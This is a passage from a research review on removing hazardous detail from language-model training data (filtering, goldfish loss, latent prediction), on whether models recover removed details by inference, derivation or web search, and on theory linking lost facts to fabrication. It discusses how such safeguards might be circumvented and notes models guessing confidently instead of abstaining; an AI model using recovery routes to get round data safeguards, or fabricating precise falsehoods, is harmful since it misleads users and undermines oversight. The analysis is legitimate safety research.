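Practical drawbacks may explain some of the caution about filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the expense of filtering very large datasets, classification errors and damage to data quality. Filtering took little computation in *Deep Ignorance*, so expert labelling and the loss of useful text are probably bigger obstacles than computation.

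### Selecting by subject or by predictability

Subject-based methods and abstraction-favoring objectives would remove different details from the same training text. No experiment has directly compared the two on hazardous knowledge, so the predictions below are based on how each method works.

| Method | What determines the loss of a detail | A dangerous quantity that many sources describe | A rare but harmless medical dose |
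|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction | Whether it helps predict other things | Probably kept if its effects are visible | May be lost |
| Goldfish loss | A hash of the preceding words | Kept | Lost only if hidden in every source |
| Deduplication | How many of its sources are copies | Kept | May be lost if most sources are copies |
| Document or token filtering | Its subject | Lost if the classifier works | Kept unless the classifier mistakes it for the target subject |

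The goldfish loss and loss masking share a formula, so they are easy to compare. Suppose a fifth of all training tokens are about medicine. With k at 5, the goldfish loss hides a fifth of the tokens from every subject, so the model still trains on four-fifths of the medical ones. Loss masking with a perfect subject filter hides the same number of tokens overall, but it hides every medical token and no others, so it removes five times as many medical tokens as the goldfish loss.

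Predictability is an even less reliable sign of danger. Pendharkar's encoder lost the patch that its agent needed, and a latent-prediction model could similarly lose a harmless dose because it was hard to predict, yet keep a dangerous one that was easier to predict.

Unlike subject filters, abstraction-favoring objectives do not require anyone to list the hazards in advance. A filter cannot remove material about a danger its designers did not think of, and its classifier needs examples to learn from. The objectives could in principle offer some protection against unforeseen hazards, but so far there is little evidence that they make a model lose facts without also making it generally weaker.

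Subject filters also remove more than procedural detail. One filtered model that Rathi and Radford tested described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, so it had lost basic medical concepts as well as doses. The experiments therefore show that a model can be ignorant of a whole subject, but they do not show that it can understand a subject's principles while lacking the details needed to carry out its procedures.

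Researchers could adapt token filtering to test this. A classifier could mark only a subject's quantities, conditions and fixes for exclusion from the loss, leaving in explanations of the principles. In medicine, the model would still learn how a drug works but would get no direct training on the dose. Researchers could then compare its scores on doses and on mechanisms with those of models trained with either ordinary token filtering or the goldfish loss.

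## Can a model that keeps the principles recover the missing details?

A model that knows how a drug works but not the dose could infer the dose from related facts that stayed in the training data, work it out from the principles, or read it in a source that a user supplies or a search returns. How much protection comes from omitting such details depends on which of these the model can do.

### Inferring a detail from related facts

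In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use hints scattered across other documents to infer a fact that developers had removed from its training data. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, the distances included random errors of up to 200 km, and no statement gave a coded city's real name.

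When asked for the name, the models gave the right one 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4 did better. Neither model wrote out any reasoning. The inference seems to have happened during training, because GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when up to 200 of the statements were in the prompt instead.

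When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56% figure probably overstates how well the model recovers hidden cities in general. A model that had lost the oven temperature for an unusual rye loaf might similarly err towards 230 °C, because so many white bread recipes give that temperature.

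The training data were also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 statements per city and nothing irrelevant. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But Rathi and Radford conclude from their filtering experiments that models can learn a capability from short runs of tokens inside otherwise harmless documents, and a filter can easily miss these.

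Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions that a model reaches without the reasoning steps appearing in its prompt or its output. One example is a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices, without ever mentioning risk, and it then described itself as "risk-loving". Most tests on stronger models measure something simpler, which is whether a model can silently combine facts it already knows. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died:

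| Model | Two facts combined | Three facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. The figures for Gemini are slightly uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning and had to use a workaround. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large.

Models do much worse with facts they have just learned. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o and three other models on invented facts, such as who a character had married and where the spouse was born. The models learned the separate facts but scored at chance when asked for the birthplace of a character's spouse. They could, however, combine two facts that had appeared in the same document, or an invented fact with one from pretraining.

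Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same gap in small models trained from scratch. The models recalled 97% of the single facts about invented people but correctly answered about 1% of the two-step questions. Training on combined facts raised this to as much as 76% for the people those facts described, but did not improve answers about anyone else. Increasing model size alone may not close the gap quickly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens did not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question, although the prompt contained all the necessary facts.

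These limits offer little protection in practice, because they apply only when the model has to answer immediately. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested combined the same invented facts well when they could write out the steps, and most users would let them. The tests are also easier than recovery, because every fact the model needs is still in its weights or its prompt. A model that has lost an oven temperature has to reconstruct it from indirect evidence.

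*Under the Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers removed the text that supported particular facts and trained small models on what was left. With Wikipedia as the training data, the full model had learned only 261 facts that the filtered model had not. With web text, the number was 52. The numbers could be this low because the filtered models inferred facts from related text, because the filter missed some passages, or because the models guessed correctly on a multiple-choice test. Filtering improved some answers, which suggests that the test was noisy.

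### Working a detail out from principles

Some values follow from theory. For small swings, a pendulum of length L has a period of

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With L at 1 metre and g at 9.81 metres per second squared, T is about 2.0 seconds. A model that had never read this number could derive it from Newton's laws, provided it remembered g, which somebody had to measure.

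A good baking time depends on the flour, the tin, the oven and how dark a crust people like, so bakers find it by trial. Theory helps a little, because the time heat takes to reach the middle of a loaf grows roughly with the square of its thickness. If a loaf 10 cm thick needs 40 minutes, one 8 cm thick should need about 26. But this calculation has to start from a measured baking time. A model that has lost one such time can therefore often estimate it from the others, but not if it has lost them all.

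In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier theory for a similar distinction between arbitrary facts, which have to be observed, such as the year a novel came out, and systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as which of two decimals is larger. They argue that scientific discoveries fit neither description, because the evidence makes some candidates more plausible than others without settling which is true. The same applies to many values found by trial.

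They trained models to propose answers to problems in materials science and genomics, and counted exact matches with results that came out after the models' knowledge ended. The models found some of them, so a model can sometimes arrive at a result that it has never read. But it also produces false candidates. If γ is the average probability that one of the model's plausible candidates is true, then

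expected true answers / expected false answers = γ / (1 − γ)

If ten baking times are equally plausible and only one is right, γ is 0.1, and the model gives nine wrong baking times for every right one. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism produces both hallucinations and correct inferences from new facts.

The number of trials needed to find the right values depends on how soon mistakes show. Suppose a procedure has twelve unknown quantities with five plausible values each. If each quantity can be checked separately, 60 trials are enough. If nothing works until all twelve are right, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations to search. Most real procedures fall between these extremes because some mistakes show partway through. A baker, for example, can see that the dough hasn't risen before putting it in the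 oven. Knowing the principles also helps in choosing which quantity to change after a failure.

It is hard to tell whether a model has derived a value or remembered it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes how reasoning can help a model reach a fact already in its weights by first bringing up related facts. A fair test of derivation therefore needs a model whose training data certainly did not include the answer. One option is a model trained only on old text, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these. Another such model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on text about Lorentz's work on electrons but nothing about special relativity. Researchers could ask it how much a moving clock slows down, which follows from theory, and how long to bake a cake invented in 1950. However, it has only 3.29 billion parameters, so failure would reveal little about larger models.

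### Tacit knowledge

Some of what makes a procedure work may never have been in the training data because it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but find hard to put into words, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. A model could therefore know every published detail of a dangerous procedure and still leave a beginner unable to carry it out. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a high quiz score overstates the danger, and removing written details reduces the danger less than the drop in the score suggests.

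The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

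The models seem to have helped people get further, since the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but there were so few successes that the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because people needed to see how the work is done. The models also often got the specifics wrong in one of the tasks, so tacit knowledge was not the only problem.

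The trial did not compare models with and without procedural details, but removing those details could hardly have reduced the help its models gave by much. The models had been through ordinary training and gave novices no measurable advantage in finishing the work. Newer models may help more, in which case removing the details could have a larger effect. Models might also convey some tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this by having models put experienced tutors' skills into words for beginners. But tutoring is mostly talking, so it may be much easier to write down than work done by hand.

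### Reading the detail in a source

A model doesn't need to derive a detail that it can look up. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers on the subject they had filtered out, and had another model write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking lowered these scores.

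Because the questions were so easy with the abstract, the result shows that filtered models can read about the subject, but not that they can assemble a procedure from several difficult papers. Assembling one probably takes an understanding of the field, which document filtering also damages. A model that had lost only the details would keep this understanding, so it should use a source better than a filtered model does. The curvature edit fits this prediction, since it damaged closed-book recall far more than open-book answers.

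This question matters most for agents, which are models that can use software such as a web browser to carry out a task. Any detail that an abstraction-favoring objective makes a model lose was in its training text, much of which comes from the public web, so an agent with a search tool can often find the detail again. The objective makes no difference to unpublished details, which ordinary models lack too.

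O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That seems right for a single fact that is easy to find. It is less convincing when the details are scattered across many papers that disagree, because an agent could read them all and a beginner might not know what to search for.

Moving details out of the weights gives developers who run a model on their own servers some control over access to those details. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could open databases of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. Developers could also monitor or block searches, but neither measure works for a downloaded model.

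### How much do missing details matter?

People who think missing details matter can argue that recovering them is slow and unreliable. The model may give a more familiar value instead of the right one, as it did with Istanbul, or offer nine wrong answers for each right one. A user who lacks the expertise to choose between the answers has to test them, and each test uses time and materials and may attract attention. An imperfect safeguard can still stop people who would give up after a few failures.

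The opposing argument is that missing details matter less as models improve. A strong reasoner can derive whatever follows from theory, look up whatever is public, and use the principles to work out why its attempts at the rest fail. For a capable agent with unrestricted web access, this argument seems stronger. The argument that missing details limit a model is stronger when the model has no search tool, the values must be found by trial and error, and mistakes show only at the end.

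A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran could help decide between the two positions, using a harmless craft that the participants don't know. It would need two matched models, one trained without the craft's quantities and fixes. Four groups of beginners would try the craft, each with a different aid: the complete model, the model without details, that same model with web search, or web search alone. The most useful measure would be how many attempts each group needed to succeed, since a quiz wouldn't show how much trial and error was involved.

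If the group using the model without details needed many more attempts than the group using the complete model, the missing details would be a real obstacle. If adding web search removed the difference, omitting details would be a safeguard only for models kept offline. Researchers would then have to repeat the trial with models that reason better, because the two sides disagree most about whether the gap will last.

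## Does less exact memory lead to more fabrication?

A model that has lost a detail and can't recover it may write a false one instead. Statistical theory gives a minimum rate for such errors in a model that is well calibrated and never abstains. The theory implies that losing a passage's facts leads to more fabrication, but losing only its wording does not. Experiments so far suggest the same, although most used very small models.

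### Why a calibrated model fabricates

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies arbitrary facts, such as where a particular woman ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Its theory gives no reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as 17 being less than 252,395.

The argument has three steps:

1. The training data leave out many true facts. An estimate that Alan Turing devised gives the size of the gap. The chance that the next statement from the same source reports a missing fact is about equal to the monofact rate, which here means the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements. If 20% of the entries in a pile of diaries report something that no other entry mentions, about 20% of further entries will report something new.
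2. A calibrated model states new facts about as often as its source does, so about 20% of what it writes has to be statements it has never read.
3. The model can't tell which unread statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Almost all of that 20% is therefore false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

fabrication rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

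F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures, from 0 to 1, how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. If the monofact rate is 20%, miscalibration is 5%, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact and 100 million documents, the last two terms subtract only 0.1 percentage points. At least 14.9% of such claims the model makes are then false.

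The formula requires calibration over facts, not over words. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated over words, but they mostly wrote gibberish, so they rarely produced plausible falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the floor cannot be much higher in general. They describe a simple calibrated program that fabricates no more often than the monofact rate. It memorizes every fact in its training data and usually repeats one of them, but with a probability equal to the monofact rate, it picks a random statement that was not in that data. The program would be useless as a language model, but it shows that the floor is the amount of fabrication that remains when a model's memory for facts is perfect.

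### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions to be easy for the model, and they expect more fabrication when the data contain errors or a user asks something unusual.

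Another assumption is that the model cannot tell which unread statements are likelier to be true. This fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and predict the lunch correctly. It also fails for oven temperatures, because a model that has never read the temperature for a certain rye loaf can still assign 210 °C a far higher probability than 21 °C. For many procedural details, then, the real minimum fabrication rate is probably below the monofact rate.

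The bound also doesn't explain why models cite books and articles that don't exist, which is one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Real titles usually appear in many places, so few of them are monofacts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to fit titles into its weights along with everything else. If they are right, models fabricate references because they haven't retained facts that were in the training data.

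### Generating compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to cover errors like these. They compared writing valid statements with a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in the judging test are true ones from the training distribution, and half are falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take the test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. They prove that

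error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold.

The model can misclassify a statement in two ways. It can classify a falsehood as true, which means it assigns the falsehood a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. It can also classify a true statement as false, which means it assigns that statement too little probability. A calibrated model must then assign the missing probability to other statements below the threshold, nearly all of which are false. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can affect only half of the test.

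For example, a model that never learned someone's birthday can't recognize the right date. It does best on the test by rejecting every date, which is wrong for the half that are true. Doubling this 50% error rate gives an error rate near 100% when the model has to write a date, which makes sense because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If the model never learned 20% of all birthdays, the same calculation gives an error rate of 20%.

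This version allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. It also works for birthdays, where the earlier formula fails because there are only 364 falsehoods per fact. This makes the term 300F/H equal to 0.82, which cancels any realistic monofact rate. The matching term in the new theorem is 2/364, or about 0.005.

The judging test matters here mainly because it covers mistakes from any cause, not just missing data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his". The last two words are the same in both cases, so the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trained on. An objective that made a model unable to distinguish 230 °C from 200 °C would cause the same kind of error, even if thousands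 of recipes gave the right temperature.

### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

Both results depend on calibration, which suggests that a badly calibrated model might avoid fabricating. *Innovation* shows that, within this theory, it can do so only if its innovation rate, the share of its output that is absent from its training data, is zero. A model with a higher rate can spread its probability over many statements absent from its training data, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few. It has no basis for choosing those few, so it almost certainly chooses false ones.

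Let g be the innovation rate, K the largest possible number of facts, and U the number of unread statements. With a probability of at least 1 − d,

fabrication rate ≥ g × (1 − K/(dU))

With a million facts, a billion unread statements and d at 5%, the term in brackets is 0.98. A model that writes unread statements 10% of the time therefore fabricates at least 9.8% of the time. The proof needs fewer assumptions than the strongest version of the 2024 bound, and collecting more data doesn't weaken its result.

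The paper's lower bound on fabrication based on missing facts is much weaker, because it divides the share of missing facts by K + 1. With a million facts and 20% missing, the bound is about 0.00002%, which is too low to matter in practice. The innovation rate is more useful, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate it.

However, innovation can produce true statements. A model could correctly derive the period of a pendulum from Newton's laws without ever having read the result. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that all unread statements are equally likely to be true.

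The paper's experiments are also small. In one, the researchers trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of the models' sentences that were new closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each sentence could be a review, so the experiment measured nonsense more than false facts.

### How forgetting adds to the floor

The theory counts distinct facts, and many documents can state the same fact in different words. A model that loses only wording therefore has the same error floor as before. Recitation does offer some protection, since a recipe recited in full includes the right temperature. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only repeated true training documents would never make an error. But it would be a very poor model of language in general.

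Losing facts is different, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20% of the facts a model has to state were never in its training data, and it has forgotten another 10%. If it is calibrated, always answers, and has no clue about any of these facts, about 30% of its statements are false. If it can narrow each forgotten fact to three equally likely values, it gets a third of them right, and about 27% of its statements are false. If it gives a vague but true answer for each forgotten fact, the figure stays at 20%.

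By this reasoning, the goldfish loss should add very little fabrication. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 statements in which 200 facts appear once, 50 appear twice in different words, and a few famous facts account for the remaining 700. The monofact rate is then 20%. With k at 4, the loss hides a quarter of the key tokens, leaving about 750 usable statements. About 169 facts appear exactly once among these, so the rate rises to 22.5%. With k at 50, as in Apertus, it rises only to 20.2%. These figures assume that each fact depends on one token and that the model can't infer the hidden ones.

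Differentially private training should add much more fabrication. The 2024 floor on fabrication assumes that a model can learn a fact from a single appearance, which private training is designed to prevent. A model that learns only facts it has read many times, like the private GPT-2 models of Ramesh and colleagues, effectively lacks every rarer fact, so the monofact rate greatly understates its expected rate of fabrication.

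Data filtering fits the theory less well. A model calibrated to filtered text would rarely mention the filtered subject, so it would have few chances to fabricate claims about it. The problem arises when a user asks about the subject, because the question is then unlike the training data. Kalai and colleagues list this mismatch as a separate cause of error.

### Film facts and biographies

Miao and Kearns tested the 2024 bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026) by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 lists, then generated 10,000 of its own.

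As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, fabrication rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate.

A bigram model makes false statements by combining parts of statements about different films, such as a film's correct director and another film's genre. This is partly a failure of memory, and Miao and Kearns mention that models with a longer context memorized better and fabricated less. Their observation fairly directly supports a link between exact memory and accuracy, but only in models far simpler than any in use today.

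They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again fabricated less, and learned faster, when more of the biographies appeared repeatedly.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the original set of biographies but repeated some of them. In the last third of training, they showed a random 5% of the examples ten times as often. Fabrication by T5-Small, the smallest model, fell by about 40%.

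The result varied with the type of model. T5 models read their input with one network and write with another, while GPT-2 uses a single network. Late repetition made both GPT-2 models fabricate more. Early repetition helped them, but only by 8–10%. This smaller figure is the better guide to current language models because most of them, like GPT-2, use a single network. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models.

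Miao and Kearns also report that repeating examples significantly reduced fabrication in 6 of 8 configurations. However, the test their main text describes compared calibration before and after the repetition, not fabrication. That test is good evidence that repetition changes a model's confidence, but weaker evidence that it makes the model more truthful.

### Should developers keep the duplicates?

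Miao and Kearns argue that these results challenge the practice of deduplicating everything. The monofact rate seems to support their argument. In another example with 1,000 statements, 200 facts appear once, 100 facts appear on pages with five copies each, and a few famous facts make up the other 300 statements. The monofact rate is 20%. Deduplication leaves 600 statements, and 300 of them state a fact that appears only once, so the rate rises to 50%.

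But the deduplicated data contain the same facts as before. The theory requires independent samples, and five copies of one page count as one sample. The 20% therefore underestimated how often a new, original page would contain a fact missing from the training data, and most of the apparent rise corrects that error. Deduplication can still increase fabrication, because a model is less likely to remember a fact that appears once in training instead of five times.

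Repetition can also lower the monofact rate without teaching the model many rare facts. In the T5-Small experiment, the rate was 27.65%. Counting the extra copies as data lowers it to about 18%, mostly because they add 45% more examples. Yet 95% of the facts that appeared once still appear only once.

Miao and Kearns offer an explanation that fits this. Repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it states them more often and guesses less about the rest. That lowers the fabrication rate when the model chooses what to write about, but it doesn't help much when a user asks about one of the other facts. In their tests with prompts, accuracy stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while a model that continued ordinary training kept improving. They say fabrication fell with no loss of accuracy, which is true compared with the model before repetition but not compared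 with ordinary training.

In the bigram experiments, repeating every example equally had no effect, because it didn't make any facts more common relative to the others. Miao and Kearns expect better results from repeating only the monofacts, but they have not tested this. They also used exact copies and did not compare them with paraphrases. Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases teach a model about as much as copies do, so a developer who wanted less fabrication without more recitation could remove accidental copies and then add reworded versions of reliable pages that state rare facts.

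It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to large-scale pretraining. The models were small, were already pretrained, and learned from short biographies with a fixed list of attributes. The experiments also repeated known true facts, whereas deduplication removes whatever people happened to copy, including advertisements and templates. The added training is another obstacle. Repeating 5% of the data ten times makes training about 45% longer, which would add almost 7 trillion tokens to the 15 trillion used for Apertus.

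### Vague truths and precise falsehoods

A model that has lost a detail can give a less specific answer instead of a false one. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. Someone who has forgotten the day but remembers the season can honestly give the second answer. A model that reliably did this would come close to the hoped-for result, in which losing details makes a model safer without making it dishonest.

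Next-token prediction does little to train a model to answer this way. Recipes nearly always give one temperature, so a model that imitates them does too, even when it has only narrowed the temperature for a loaf to 220, 230 or 240 °C and "between 220 and 240 °C" would be true. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is also unlikely to break off and admit it has no idea, because its training text contains few such retractions. Later training can change this, but much of it rewards confident guesses.

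This suggests that a model missing a detail usually produces a precise falsehood when the format calls for something precise. The clearest measurement comes from VaultGemma, a privately trained model. In the encyclopedia articles that Ramesh and colleagues checked, it made more false claims than Gemma 2 in place of facts it lacked, though its smaller size may partly explain the difference.

For other methods the evidence is thinner:

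- **Latent prediction.** The few printed examples from LLM-JEPA include both outcomes. The vase it invented in a photo caption is a precise falsehood, while "disease process" in place of "etiology" is closer to a vague truth.
- **Data filtering.** Rathi and Radford let their filtered models answer health questions in their own words, but the score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many of the others were vague and how many were false.
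- **The goldfish loss.** Hans, Xu and their colleagues mainly reported recitation and benchmark scores. On a multiple-choice benchmark a model has to pick one of the printed options, so it can neither hedge nor invent anything.
- **Unlearning.** The WMDP scores have the same problem. A model that scores 25% might write a false answer, a vague one or gibberish if someone asked the question without options.

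A fabrication has to be plausible, so gibberish would not count as one. A method that damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish could therefore lower its fabrication rate while making it useless.

### Does writing one token at a time cause fabrication?

Another explanation blames the way models write. Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of JEPAs, has long criticized models that generate text token by token, with each token depending on the ones before it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, sets out an argument that he attributes to LeCun. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake from which the model can't recover, the probability that a text of T tokens contains no mistake is

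(1 − e)^T

With e at 1%, this falls to half after about 70 tokens and to under 1% after 500. Even with e at 0.1%, it falls to half after about 700 tokens.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The first assumption, at least, is false for real text. A model writing a 500-token recipe is almost certain of most of the words, and the risk lies mainly in a few quantities. If each of twelve quantities has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole recipe is right 89% of the time.

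A model can return to sensible text after a mistake, but the mistake, such as a wrong oven temperature, stays in the text. Removing it requires a way to detect the error and let the model go back. This works for mathematical proofs, where software can check each step. Miranda proposes fitting both the simple formula and a mathematical model that includes recovery to real success rates, but reports no results.

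In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google, LeCun doesn't use this formula or mention hallucination. He complains that a pure language model produces its answer one token after another instead of searching, which would mean proposing several solutions and checking which is best. He thinks the search should take place among abstract representations instead of words. He also says that developers can train a model on common questions, but that there is always a long tail of others on which it produces nonsense.

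The strongest reply is that writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference. As Kalai and Vempala explain, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict tokens is the same as training it to predict whole documents. Suppose half of all recipes say "230 °C for 30 minutes" and half say "180 °C for 60 minutes". A model that has learned this picks a temperature and then the time that goes with it, so its recipes have the same distribution as if it had chosen each one whole. A calibrated model that produced entire documents at once would still have to fabricate at about the monofact rate. Kalai and colleagues add that people also speak one word at a time.

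The reply leaves out the limits of computation, as both papers acknowledge. A real model may begin a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, such as "She was born on", because it didn't first check whether it could supply the date. Search could help with that, and even more with plans and calculations, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But searching through 365 possible birthdays doesn't help a model that can't identify the right one. For arbitrary facts, missing knowledge seems to be a more basic cause of fabrication than the order of the words.

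LeCun's remark about the long tail is closer to this view than the compounding formula is, but his remedy might make it harder for models to state arbitrary facts correctly. He wants models to learn representations that drop whatever they can't predict, and he compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules. The law is reliable because people don't use it to locate a particular molecule. A birthday is more like the position of a molecule, since little else in the data predicts it. If a model's representation has dropped the date and a user asks for it, the model can give a vague answer, say that it doesn't know, or guess.

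## Can a model that remembers less know when it does not know?

To abstain when it has lost a detail, a model needs an internal signal that the detail is missing, and it has to act on that signal. A model with very few facts can do both. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program with a calculator and a small database of questions and answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never fabricates an answer.

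### Confidence under each kind of loss

Cross-entropy pushes a model towards accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 in a large group of sentences, but "warm" is the next word in only 60% of them. Counting only whether the word is "warm", its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98

If the model lowered its probability to 0.6, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67

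and no other probability would give a lower one.

Kalai and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They consider multiplying the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. They show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has the same size as the model's miscalibration at that threshold. If the model is miscalibrated, a small change in s therefore lowers the loss, so further training could still improve the model. This is a weak kind of calibration, since a model that gives every possible text the same probability also meets it. Measurements on GPT-4 are more convincing. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards chosen behaviour.

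A model does not need a good memory for its doubt to be detectable. If it has forgotten a proving time and divides its probability among three values, those probabilities reflect its doubt. Software can often detect this by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, as with the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave. Kalai and colleagues also cite research that found signals in a model's internal states about whether its answer was right.

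Deduplication, the goldfish loss and LLM-JEPA all keep the cross-entropy loss on tokens, so they should preserve this kind of calibration. Token-level filtering is different because it leaves nearly all the tokens on one subject out of the loss. If a filtered model is overconfident about medicine, hardly anything in its pretraining corrects that overconfidence.

A model trained only by latent prediction has no probabilities to correct. For the hidden roll with either poppy seeds (+1) or sesame seeds (−1), the best prediction was 0. If the encoder also represents a plain roll as 0, the predictor gives the same output when the roll is certainly plain as when it is equally likely to be poppy or sesame, so the output doesn't show whether the model is uncertain.

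One remedy is to add a decoder that turns the embedding into probabilities for words and to train it with cross-entropy. Another is to predict a distribution of embeddings, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues do for images. During training, one network sees both the visible and hidden parts of an image and proposes a distribution, q, for the variable z. A second network sees only the visible part and proposes its own distribution, p. The loss is

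L = E‖g(c, z) − sg(t)‖² + β · KL(q ‖ p)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and β sets the weight of the KL term. After training, the software draws several values of z from p and compares the resulting predictions. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that the predictions varied more where the model's errors were larger. The method also classified images slightly better than I-JEPA, although the main comparisons used a single run.

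The spread's correlation with error shows which predictions deserve less trust, but not whether a given prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The spread also doesn't measure uncertainty about details that the embedding can't represent. If the encoder maps 200 °C and 230 °C to the same embedding, every draw gives that embedding and the spread is zero, even though the model can't tell the two temperatures apart. Latent prediction could therefore remove a detail without leaving any sign in the spread that it is missing.

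### Why guessing pays

A model with well-calibrated probabilities may still guess when it is unsure instead of abstaining. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, and a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes.

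*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four of the most widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. The incentive to guess is clearest on multiple-choice questions, where even a model that knows nothing scores higher on average by guessing. Some developers also use GSM8K for rewards in reinforcement learning, and a response without the right number then earns nothing, however honest it is. Changing how a leaderboard counts abstentions would directly change training only where developers also train on the benchmark.

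A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k at 3, the expected score is 4p − 3, so answering pays only above 75% confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
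|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
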